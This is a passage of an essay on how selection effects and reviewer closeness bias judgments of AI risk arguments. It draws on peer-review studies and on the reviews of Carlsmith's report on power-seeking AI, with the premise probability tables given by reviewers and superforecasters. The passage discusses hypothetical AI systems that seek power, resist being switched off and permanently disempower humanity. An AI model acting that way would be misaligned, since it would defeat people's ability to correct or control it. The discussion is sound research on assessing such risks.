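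Rob Bensinger, who worked in research communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, replied to Sempere that people would also produce and share many arguments for AI risk if those arguments were correct. He thought the number of arguments suggested bias only if there was some reason to think people would have made them even if they were wrong. He didn't think money was such a reason for MIRI. MIRI began with the goal of building AGI as quickly as possible, came to believe that AGI was dangerous, and lost its first big donor, Peter Thiel, who thought it had become too gloomy. Bensinger added that machine learning researchers greatly outnumber people working on existential risk from AI, and that the researchers' incentives mostly favour arguing that AI is safe.

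MIRI's history is good evidence that its staff didn't just believe whatever their donors wanted, but Trammell's filter doesn't require anyone to have a bad motive. Bensinger also conceded that people looking for arguments against AI risk had put in shallower effort, enough to win a debate at the water cooler, which is close to what Sempere's colleague had said. They disagree mainly about how much this matters. Bensinger thought that after decades of debate, readers could find the important arguments on both sides with a little extra searching. That is plausible for arguments already written down, but searching can't find objections that nobody stayed long enough to think of.

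Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon on the forum LessWrong, raised a different objection to Trammell's argument. For a while he didn't fully accept the case for AI risk, because it was complicated and he could imagine clever people convincing him of something false. Then, over about four years, he read the critics' replies and came to take the critics less seriously, because they didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies are some evidence in an argument's favour, but thought that selection effects were usually too strong for anyone to learn much from them.

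How much Arnold should have learned from bad replies depends on who wrote them. In the ten-step example, 55% of the sceptics leave by the third step. They will misunderstand the later steps whether or not those steps are true, so their bad replies are almost no evidence either way. Bad replies from people who had worked through all ten steps would be much stronger evidence. Arnold says he has since seen critics who engage with most of the real points. None has convinced him that AI isn't extremely risky, but some have made him think that a different response to the risk might be best. That is a good reason for an organiser to want more critics like them.

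### Filters on outsiders

An invitation to discuss AI risk appeals most to people who already take it seriously. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book co-written by Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment was about 50% beforehand. AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question in 2023. The book's title probably discouraged some sceptics from attending, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Harvard respondents were told to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced a lot since 2023.

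In that audience, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The audience would still have looked like a good source of outsiders, because about half of the 89 worked outside academia, in scientific and other fields, and another 15% were retired.

Many academics are wary of the subject. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, told Transformer that the suspicion resembled what people feel towards someone trying to convert them to a religion. Others rarely encounter the arguments, because insiders don't publish them in the venues these academics read. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual machine learning venues, a common answer was that they already worked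 with everyone they wanted to talk to.

Personal recommendations also bias the pool. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) covers six researchers found through conference papers and five chosen because their opinions on safety seemed especially useful. Those five had thought about alignment unusually much, unlike most of the researchers in Gates's larger conference sample. An organiser who asks around for a thoughtful outsider will tend to get someone who has already heard several rounds of the argument and stayed engaged.

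Money also affects outsiders. Sempere remarked that MIRI paid Bensinger to communicate its research, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone. According to Bensinger, academics have a strong incentive to ignore the topic because papers about it are hard to publish in top journals. Contests like those of 2022 and 2023 reward dissent, but only after critics have done the work, and only if the judges like it.

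Engineers at AI companies have paid jobs close to the subject, but they can't always say what they think. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee said that staff avoided projects they didn't expect to get clearance to publish. If these accounts are right, an engineer might be free to call an argument too pessimistic but not too optimistic, and the organiser would miss the second kind of criticism.

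Outsiders who are persuaded also tend to stop being outsiders. At Harvard, 60% of the people who had heard only a little about AI risk raised their estimates after about an hour, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Of the researchers Gates interviewed who answered a follow-up months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

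Suppose that 100 arms-control specialists study the treaty argument, and the 30 it convinces take jobs in AI safety. An organiser who consults only the 70 who remain in arms control will find that they all reject the argument, even though 30 of the original 100 accepted it. If the organiser consults only the 30 who moved, everyone with an arms-control background who works on AI will seem to agree with the author. This filter makes an argument look worse to anyone who listens only to outsiders, so their scepticism needs as much discounting as the insiders' agreement.

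### What dissent costs an insider

Some insiders begin to doubt a premise after joining the field. Whether they tell an organiser depends partly on what they would lose by doing so.

A small group of donors pays for much of the field's research and training, according to Transformer, and staff move between these funders and the organisations that do the research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has hired people from the funder Coefficient Giving and from AI companies. Colleagues are also often friends or partners. A researcher who criticises a popular plan may therefore be criticising a funder's strategy and a future employer's main project, and threatening a friend's job.

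Reputation also matters for getting work. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer it was much easier to take on someone he already knew. The AI Alignment Forum, where many researchers publish, admits new members only after they have earned significant trust from existing ones, and its moderators say a job in alignment isn't enough to qualify. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who also noted the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation. The paper proposes that researchers publish their materials and red-teaming results so that strangers can challenge a claim without needing anyone's trust.

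This evidence makes it plausible that dissenters risk losing grants or friendships, but it doesn't show that anyone has. The person who asked Transformer for anonymity, fearing professional retaliation, was describing OpenAI's review of publications, not the safety community's treatment of critics. Some insiders criticise the field openly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, "misguided", and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. However, a trainee on a short grant has more to fear from speaking openly than Hendrycks, who runs an organisation.

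The pressure doesn't always push people towards higher estimates of risk. In 2023 Bensinger thought that the most comfortable position within effective altruism was a medium probability of doom. He wrote that some groups of friends would think a person foolish for worrying about AI at all, while others would think a person foolish for putting the chance of catastrophe below 90%.

Sempere noticed that people who moved to the Bay Area often became more worried about AI, and he took this as a sign of social pressure. Bensinger thought there was some pressure, but less than people outside the community feel to worry less. He said that having peers to discuss the idea with had made it easier for him to weigh a risk that sounded like science fiction. Both explanations fit the change in people's views when they arrive, so it would be more informative to know what happens when they leave. If their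 estimates of the risk fell although they had heard no new arguments, that would support Sempere.

An organiser can make dissent less risky by collecting answers to the premise list anonymously. If 30% of insiders doubt a premise but only a third of those will say so under their own names, the chance that at least one of six insiders reports a doubt is 47%, compared with 88% if they all answer honestly. Anonymity works less well in a small field, where colleagues may recognise one another's opinions.

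### Widening the pool

Organisers can try to recruit critics before they have formed a view. For example, they could offer arms-control historians a fee to review an argument about a treaty, and reveal that it concerns AI only after they commit. If anyone then withdraws, the organiser at least learns that the filter is operating. This will work less well as more experts become familiar with the subject. Even in early 2022, 76% of the researchers Gates interviewed had heard of AI safety.

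Genuine newcomers also make unreliable judges. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, AI Impacts asked about 570 Americans to estimate the chance of extinction or disempowerment before and after reading one short argument. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. In an earlier round that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy that said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Readers rated it the third most compelling.

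So a newcomer's vote after a few minutes of reading is worth very little. Newcomers can become useful once they have learned more, but the Harvard results suggest they may pick up the opinions of whoever teaches them. It would be safer for them to study a written version of the argument and record their objections before meeting anyone who defends it.

Paying people to hear the whole case addresses Trammell's problem more directly. The organiser has to pay readers for finishing, whatever their verdict, and can ask them to write down their objection to each step they reject, then grant the step for the sake of argument and continue. If twenty people start the ten-step argument and leave whenever they are unconvinced, about three will hear the last step, and there is only about an even chance that any of them will reject it. If the organiser pays all twenty to finish, about four will reject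 it.

Gates's project came fairly close to this. Gates cold-emailed researchers, paid them, and presented two arguments for concern: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will resist being switched off. The researchers split fairly evenly over whether the arguments were valid. Of the 95 who responded to the first, 55 said at some point that it was valid. Safety researchers would probably have been much closer to unanimous.

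Because these researchers hadn't sought out the topic, Gates could also examine which kinds of researcher found the arguments convincing. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that sympathetic researchers tended to work at higher-ranked universities and have better citation records. This is evidence against the idea that the arguments survive only because the most able critics disengage. The evidence is mild, because Gates did not correct for making many comparisons and a good citation record does not guarantee good judgement about strategy.

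The project also shows how easily the filter returns. Gates was less likely to ask about working on alignment when a researcher had already rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them. As a result, convinced researchers got more of the later questions. Gates also thought that the relationship between interviewer and interviewee affected how open people were, regardless of how persuasive the arguments were. Interviews of 40 to 60 minutes also can't produce the objections that Sempere's colleague thought might take years to develop.

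Former members of the community have usually heard the later steps of the argument, and they have less to lose by disputing them. Sempere quoted a cofounder of the Center for Applied Rationality who had left and who alleged that its workshops on better thinking had also served to frighten people about AI in a particular way. Bensinger answered that he had attended two of the workshops and neither had seemed dishonest to him. The exchange may help explain how people came to their beliefs, but it doesn't show whether any premise is true. An organiser should therefore ask former members which premise they stopped believing, and why. Some will have left because of low pay or a quarrel and have no objection to the argument.

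It may also help to ask sceptics who would represent them best, and to ask the author's allies which critic they find hardest to answer. The Forecasting Research Institute found some participants for its adversarial collaboration by referral, and some journals let authors suggest reviewers. Sceptics may name someone famous who stopped reading at step 2, while the allies may name a friend whose objections no longer trouble them. A critic whom both sides recommend is probably a good choice. But people can only recommend critics they have heard of, and in Trammell's model most of the people who would object to the later steps left before they got that far.

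## What studies of scientific review show about close and distant reviewers

After finding willing critics, an organiser must decide how close they should be to the author. Economists and sociologists have measured how this closeness affects reviewers' verdicts on grant applications and journal articles. Some found that close reviewers are kinder than distant ones, while others found close reviewers harsher.

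### Favour and knowledge on grant panels

The economist Danielle Li studied the panels that score grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that reviewers were both more biased and better informed about projects in their own area. The details below come from Li's 2013 working paper, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, whose estimates differ slightly from the published ones.

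Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations from everybody, so applicants with close reviewers tend to be better scientists than applicants without them. NIH panels have permanent members, who serve for four years and do most of the initial scoring, and temporary members, who are similar scientists with less influence. To account for applicants' quality, Li compared those who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among them. Those applicants should be equally good on average, so any difference in their success should come from the influence of the reviewers who knew their work.

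Li's data covered more than 90,000 applications, of which about 21% won funding. Each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised an application's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points. To find out how much of this was favouritism, Li needed a measure of quality that also worked for rejected applications. Applicants for these grants have often nearly finished the research, so she matched each application to papers the applicant published around the time of the review and counted later citations to those papers.

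She estimated that favouritism raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 0.5 percentage points for each close permanent member, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality would. But panels also recognised quality better when a permanent member knew the applicant's work. In those cases, an extra 100 citations' worth of quality raised the chance of funding by 1.09 points, compared with 0.67 points otherwise.

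Li then simulated panels that treated close applicants like everyone else, which removed both the favouritism and the extra knowledge. Under 3% of applications would have had a different result, and the funded research would have earned 2% to 3% fewer citations. So close reviewers did slightly more good than harm, and Li concludes in the published paper that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

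The differences between panels were much larger. On the median panel, one standard deviation of extra quality raised an application's chances by 6.3 points. On a panel at the 75th percentile, it raised them by 13.3 points, and on the worst quarter of panels, better applications were less likely to get funding. Li suggests that some of those panels may have been favouring new investigators, which isn't necessarily a mistake. Still, removing the effect of closeness only lowered the median from 6.3 to 4.7, so an organiser would probably gain more from finding good critics than from getting their distance exactly right.

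Favouritism may also do harm that citations don't measure. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li worried that students from minorities or rural institutions might decide not to enter a field that looked like a club. An organiser who relies on insiders because they give slightly better reviews could have fewer outsiders to ask later.

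### Experts who mark harder

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, got nearly the opposite result from an experiment. A US medical school had invited short proposals for research on endocrine disease. The team randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 accomplished researchers at the school, who scored them from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

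The team measured closeness by comparing the standard medical keywords for each proposal with those for the reviewer's own publications. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones. Because reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, differences between the proposals can't explain the gap. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more of both the merits and the faults in a proposal, and that non-experts mostly miss faults, since merits are usually easier to see than technical problems.

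That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The team had no measure of the proposals' actual quality, so it couldn't show that the experts' lower scores were more accurate. Ranking each proposal by its closest reviewer's score instead of the average score moved it by about 32 places out of 150. An organiser therefore shouldn't compare specialists' scores for one argument with generalists' scores for another. If every critic also scores the same well-known argument, the organiser can at least see who marks harshly.

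The team also measured novelty by checking how many pairs of a proposal's keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel fifth of proposals received lower scores, and distant reviewers penalised them about as much as close ones did. The team couldn't rule out that these proposals were actually worse, but the result doesn't support the hope that outsiders will be more open to unusual ideas.

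Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, checked whether experts are also harsher in ordinary grant reviews, where reviewers know the applicant's name. They analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications. Reviewers rated both the application and their own expertise from 1 to 5, and those who claimed the most expertise scored applications about 0.8 points worse than those who claimed the least. This is a useful replication, but reviewers weren't assigned at random, and those confident enough to call themselves experts may be harsher anyway.

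Expertise didn't make reviewers agree more. When an application's average score put it in the top 15%, both of its reviewers rated it that highly only about a third of the time, whether they had more expertise or less.

Reviewers can also become harsher when they see other people's scores. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored projects and then saw others' scores. Evaluators were more likely to lower their own score after seeing a critical one than to raise it after seeing a higher one. Whether the other scores came from people in a similar field made no measurable difference. If close experts tend to be harsher, a panel that shares its scores early may end up nearer to those experts' view than the arguments justify. Organisers can avoid this by collecting every critic's verdict before sharing any of them.

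### Schools of thought

Grant reviewers have to predict how research will turn out, which leaves plenty of room for taste. Reviewers for the journal *PLOS ONE* make a narrower judgement, because they assess only whether a finished paper is scientifically valid, not whether it is important or original. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) examined the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to the journal in 2011 and 2012, and measured how many co-authorship steps separated each reviewer from the manuscript's nearest author. A reviewer who has written a paper with that author is one step away, and a co-author of a co-author is two.

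Reviewers scored a manuscript about 0.11 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 4, for each step closer they were to its authors in the co-authorship network. Former co-authors therefore gave scores about 0.2 points higher than reviewers three or more steps away.

Teplitskiy and colleagues think reviewers are kinder to scientists they are connected to because they belong to the same school of thought. They share views about which methods to trust, so each other's work looks sounder to them. Teplitskiy and colleagues find this a better explanation than personal loyalty, which could explain why co-authors are kind but doesn't easily explain why reviewers two steps away are kinder than strangers. Those reviewers have little to gain from helping someone they may never have met, especially at a journal that accepts about 70% of submissions and has no limit on space.

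The study can't show whether close reviewers were too generous or distant ones too strict, because it had no independent measure of validity. Editors also chose the reviewers, and well-connected authors may write better papers. But if close reviewers were more favorable because they shared the author's assumptions, excluding the author's friends and colleagues won't remove the bias, since people the author has never met may share those assumptions too.

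Teplitskiy and colleagues recount an example from Travis and Collins's study of physics grants. One committee member asked for more reports on an application because the original referees all "belonged to a mutual admiration society". The member could say this only because he or she knew the field's camps. An organiser from outside AI safety may not know that field's camps, and could recruit three critics from different organisations who all learned the subject from the same people.

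### Why the results differ

| Study | What counted as close | Did reviewers know the author's name? | Close reviewers' verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | The reviewer had cited the applicant | Yes | Kinder, and better at recognising quality |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Steps in the co-author network | Yes | Kinder |
| Boudreau and colleagues | Overlap in research topics | No | Harsher |
| Gallo and colleagues | The reviewer's own rating of their expertise | Yes | Harsher |

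Boudreau and colleagues pointed out that Li's reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed the applications as a group, either of which could have encouraged favouritism. But Gallo's reviewers also knew the applicants' names and were still harsher when they had more expertise, so knowing the names isn't enough to make close reviewers lenient.

Differences in how the studies measure closeness probably explain more. Overlap in topics and self-rated expertise mostly measure knowledge. Co-authorship also measures agreement, because people tend to write papers with those who share their approach. Two laboratories that study the same hormone and disagree about how it works will use similar keywords but write few papers together. Citations fall in between, since scientists mostly cite work they find useful but sometimes cite work they think is wrong. The pattern would make sense if knowledge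 makes reviewers harsher and better at telling good work from bad, while agreement makes them kinder.

None of the four studies measured knowledge and agreement separately, so this is only a guess. One of Gallo's results fits it. Expertise made less difference to senior reviewers' scores. Senior reviewers are more likely to know the applicant or the applicant's earlier work, and this familiarity may have softened their criticism.

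If the guess is right, it is hard to predict whether an insider will be too kind or too harsh about an AI strategy argument, because insiders usually know the subject, which makes them harsher, and agree with the argument, which makes them kinder. The harshest critic would probably be an informed dissenter, and the kindest an uninformed sympathiser. An organiser who takes votes should therefore not treat the dissenter's low score as a neutral expert opinion. This bias matters less when critics give objections, because other people can check them.

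### Reviewers whom authors suggest

*PLOS ONE* used to require authors to suggest reviewers, and it let them name people they didn't want. Editors could follow the suggestions or choose someone else. In *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably*, Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) used almost the same set of manuscripts to see what difference the suggestions made.

| Who reviewed the manuscript | Manuscripts | Accepted |
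|---|---|---|
| Only reviewers the editor chose | 4,556 | 67% |
| Some of each | 2,596 | 79% |
| Only reviewers the author suggested | 762 | 89% |

These figures probably overstate the effect of suggesting a reviewer, because the manuscripts in each row may differ in quality. Suggested reviewers rated manuscripts 0.36 points higher overall on the journal's four-step scale from reject to accept, but the gap was 0.22 points when both kinds of reviewer judged the same manuscript, which is a fairer comparison. That is still a clear difference, and it is close to the gap between former co-authors and distant reviewers. The similarity isn't surprising, since authors had suggested more than half of the co-authors who reviewed their work.

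Editors rated the suggested reviewers' reports lower for quality than those from reviewers they had chosen themselves. This is weak evidence that suggested reviewers do worse work, because the difference was small and the editors knew which reviewers they had chosen.

The lists of people whom authors wanted to exclude were even more informative. About a quarter of manuscripts came with one, and editors nearly always respected it. In the 42 cases where an excluded person and an editor's choice reviewed the same manuscript, the excluded person scored it 0.8 points lower. Authors evidently have a good idea of who will dislike their work. Some of those people may hold grudges, but others may have a serious objection that the author has already heard. An organiser could ask the author for both lists and the reason for each exclusion. Someone excluded because she doesn't believe capability depends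 on the size of training runs may be the critic the organiser needs.

Reviewers sometimes also want authors to cite them. *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?* (2025) mentions a survey in which 23% of authors said a reviewer had required unnecessary references to the reviewer's own publications. Authors may be quick to call a reference unnecessary, so the true figure could be lower. Close critics are the most likely to have relevant work of their own, so when one objects that "the author ignores an important literature", an organiser should check whether the objection identifies a flaw or is just a request for credit.

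### Asking an insider to play the outsider

If suitable outsiders are hard to find, an organiser might ask an insider to argue against a premise that the insider accepts. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested something similar in experiments on group decisions, comparing people who really held a minority view with people assigned to play devil's advocate.

In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Connell and colleagues found that real dissent led people to think about both sides of the question, while a devil's advocate tended to make them produce more arguments for what they already believed. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared real dissenters with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to believe the assigned position, one known to reject it, and one whose beliefs were unknown. Real dissenters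 stimulated more and better ideas than any of the three. Even the advocate known to believe the position did worse, which suggests that the role itself weakens the effect. People may discount an objection if they think someone has to make it.

These experiments measured how dissent affected the people who heard it, not whether a devil's advocate can find a flaw in a written argument, which is often what an organiser needs. An objection from someone playing a role can still be sound, so a devil's advocate is more useful for producing written objections than for persuading a panel to take them seriously.

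Playing a role doesn't reveal assumptions that the insider has never noticed, so the organiser should pick an assumption from the premise list for the insider to attack.

Finding something the insider really doubts is often better than assigning them a role. The safety researcher on the invented shortlist, for example, could really doubt that capability depends on the size of training runs while remaining an insider on the rest. This doesn't help with premises that every available insider accepts.

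### How far the results carry over

Li had later citations to compare decisions with, so she could conclude that close reviewers improved them. AI strategy arguments rarely have even a rough measure of quality like this, and citations would be a particularly bad one because they come mostly from the author's own community. If everyone in that community shares a blind spot, an argument that depends on it may still be widely cited. Biological Anchors, for example, gave a misleading forecast, yet many people relied on it.

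The NIH also had a much larger field to draw on than AI safety does. The average panel had 30 members at a meeting, and only two of them had cited the average applicant. Li's result therefore shows the benefit of a few close reviewers on a mostly distant panel. It doesn't support a panel of 30 AI safety insiders, most of whom might have cited the author.

NIH rules also kept applicants' co-authors and colleagues out of the discussion and the vote, so Li measured only the favouritism that remained. Favouritism could easily be stronger in a field where reviewers may be the author's friends, partners or future employers, unless the organiser applies similar rules.

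We can learn little about real outsiders from the grant studies. The most distant reviewers in the Boudreau experiment were still accomplished medical researchers at the same university, and the team warned that it hadn't compared experts with lay people. An economist reading about instrumental convergence for the first time is much further from the subject. The distant medical reviewers were more lenient, perhaps because they missed faults, but an outsider who finds the whole topic silly may be extremely harsh without identifying any faults.

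The low agreement between reviewers probably carries over to AI strategy arguments. At *PLOS ONE*, agreement on whether a paper was valid was only 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Neuroscientists have data and shared methods to refer to. People judging whether a treaty would gain five years have less to go on, so they will probably agree even less. An organiser who gets a favourable verdict from an insider and an unfavourable one from an outsider shouldn't assume that the reviewers' distance from the author explains the difference, because two insiders might well have disagreed just as much.

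## One report reviewed by community members, academics and forecasters

In 2021 Open Philanthropy sent a draft report on AI risk to reviewers, some closer to its author than others. Most of them let Open Philanthropy publish their reviews, and a group of superforecasters reviewed the report later. The reviews show how people from different backgrounds criticized the same argument, and the author has explained why the superforecasters changed his mind so little.

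In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy. They also make plans, and they model the world accurately enough to predict what gaining power would achieve.

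The argument has six premises. Carlsmith gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

1. Timelines (65%): by 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Incentives (80%): people have strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty (40%): it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy.
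4. High-impact failures (65%): some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment (40%): this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe (95%): the loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

The product is about 5%.

Carlsmith's doubts about premises 4 and 5 came mostly from how he expected people to react. Smaller accidents would probably give some warning, and companies and governments would badly want to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. A trillion dollars in damage is also only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, far short of humanity losing all its power. But he was pessimistic about international coordination, and he expected the least careful developers to proceed and put pressure on the rest.

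He was unsure of these figures. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his central estimate to more than 10%.

### Twelve reviewers

Reviewers filled in a questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, in which they summarised the argument, said what they found unclear or unconvincing, and gave a rough probability for each premise. Carlsmith would see their answers by default, but they could send private remarks to one of his colleagues. Twelve reviews are public. An academic economist who works on AI wrote another but declined to publish it.

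Six of the twelve reviewers were fairly close to Carlsmith's community: Ben Garfinkel, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The other six were further away: the academic philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace, an anonymous academic computer scientist, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team.

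Others could reasonably draw the line between insiders and outsiders elsewhere. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, called himself "less steeped in the AI debate". Thorstad rejected most of the argument but knew the literature well. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre with ties to effective altruism, later published Thorstad (2024), *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, on mathematical arguments that AI agents will seek power.

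The table lists the reviewers from the lowest overall estimate to the highest. The numbered columns are the six premises.

| Reviewer | Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | Distant | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | The report needs a positive argument that AI would seek power, and the loss of power might not be permanent |
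| Computer scientist | Distant | >99% | 50% | none | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% (possible misinterpretation) | <0.001% | The report neglects links between human misuse of AI and misaligned AI |
| Garfinkel | Close | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | Instrumental convergence is doubtful as stated, and it may be easy to select for AI that doesn't seek power |
| Aschenbrenner | Close | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | Competing AIs and institutions would keep a rogue system in check |
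| Wallace | Distant | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% | People may have to understand an AI's goals before they can build an APS system at all |
| Software engineer | Distant | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | People would learn from early warnings and prevent large failures |
| Tarsney | Distant | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | Large failures are easier to avoid, and perhaps people should have given the AIs power anyway |
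| Carlsmith | Author | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | |
| Nanda | Close | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | The report treats decisions to deploy AI as too rational |
| Levinstein | Distant | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | The report says too little about aligned AIs as a counterweight and about power that people hand over willingly |
| Lifland | Close | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | The report asks how to avoid catastrophe when it should ask how to reach safety |
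| Kokotajlo | Close | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | Useful warnings may never come, and civilisation would respond badly |
| Soares | Close | 85% | skipped | 95% | 95% for 4 to 6 together | | | >77% | Civilisation would fail even if alignment weren't very hard |

The close reviewers' estimates alone ranged from Garfinkel's 0.4% to Soares's 77% or more. An organiser who consulted only Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner would have concluded that insiders found the report far too gloomy.

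The close reviewers were still more worried on the whole, with a median estimate of about 20%, against 2% for the distant group. Counting Aschenbrenner as distant makes the medians 30% and 2%, and counting Thorstad as close makes them 9% and 2%, so the gap doesn't depend on how we classify either reviewer. But Open Philanthropy chose these twelve people, so we can't infer from their medians what the two communities think.

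Very low answers can dominate an estimate made by multiplying probabilities. Thorstad gave premise 3 a 0.1% chance and premise 5 a 0.5% chance. Replacing only those two answers with Carlsmith's raises Thorstad's overall estimate from 0.00002% to 0.7%. A follow-up discussion with him should therefore concentrate on those two premises.

The computer scientist's answer to premise 6 needed a different follow-up. The question was whether humanity's permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe if it happened. The computer scientist put the probability far below 0.1%, which means it almost certainly wouldn't be. Every other reviewer who answered gave at least 50%, so the computer scientist may have been estimating how likely the loss of power was. The published results mark the answer as a possible misinterpretation. Correcting it would still leave this reviewer's overall estimate below 1%, because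 their answer to premise 5 was so low.

### Objections from each group

Some objections were main points only for distant reviewers. Wallace challenged the assumption that developers can build APS systems without understanding them. He suspected that people can't learn to build such systems without also learning how their goals work, and he doubted that anyone would teach an AI its goals with anything as crude as training data. Carlsmith had cited climate change as a reason to doubt that countries would coordinate, and the software engineer replied that far more people can emit carbon than can build an APS system. The computer scientist thought that people misusing AI might provide the warnings that lead the world to take precautions.

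Only close reviewers raised, as a main point, the worry that dividing up the argument would bias the estimate. Soares and Kokotajlo thought that multiplying so many probabilities would make the total too low, and Lifland had a related complaint. Such objections probably come more easily to people who have spent years arguing over these estimates. But close reviewers weren't the only ones who wanted a different structure. Nanda wanted a separate premise for warning signs, and the software engineer wanted a simpler argument with less detail.

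The two groups also shared some objections. Garfinkel had read earlier drafts and discussed them with Carlsmith, yet he shared Thorstad's doubts about instrumental convergence. In his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he gave the example of a couch potato who makes plans and understands what power is but mostly stays in and plays video games. Carlsmith replied that a couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, so even an unambitious agent will take power if doing so is easy enough. He thought the hard task was to build a couch potato that also far outperforms humans at science and strategy, but he conceded that many excellent scientists are fairly unambitious in other respects.

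Closeness didn't prevent misunderstandings either. Garfinkel used "planning" to mean improving a system's general way of behaving by learning from simulated experience, so he thought a simple network with fixed weights couldn't plan. Carlsmith meant choosing an action by predicting its effects, which he thought such a network could do. They had discussed the report before without noticing the difference.

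Aschenbrenner's main objection rested partly on a misreading of Carlsmith's argument. He argued that China and Amazon are powerful agents whose aims differ from other people's, and that competition keeps them in check. Carlsmith answered that his argument doesn't require one AI to defeat all the others, since humans also compete with one another and still decide what happens to chimpanzees. The remaining disagreement is about whether people, with whatever AI they control, could keep up with the systems outside their control.

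### Twenty-one superforecasters

Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have 21 superforecasters review the report. They first worked alone, in September 2022. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and made their final forecasts in May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median, working alone | Superforecasters' median, after discussion |
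|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the last three much lower ones. Combining their final answers on the first three with his on the last three gives a risk of about 10%, while the reverse combination gives 0.1%. The superforecasters mostly agreed that people would build dangerous systems, but expected people to contain the damage.

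Working alone, the 21 superforecasters gave widely varying estimates of the overall risk. Five gave 5% or more, and a sixth wrote "20% or around 0%". The ten whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts also disagreed, with estimates ranging from about 0% to 15%.

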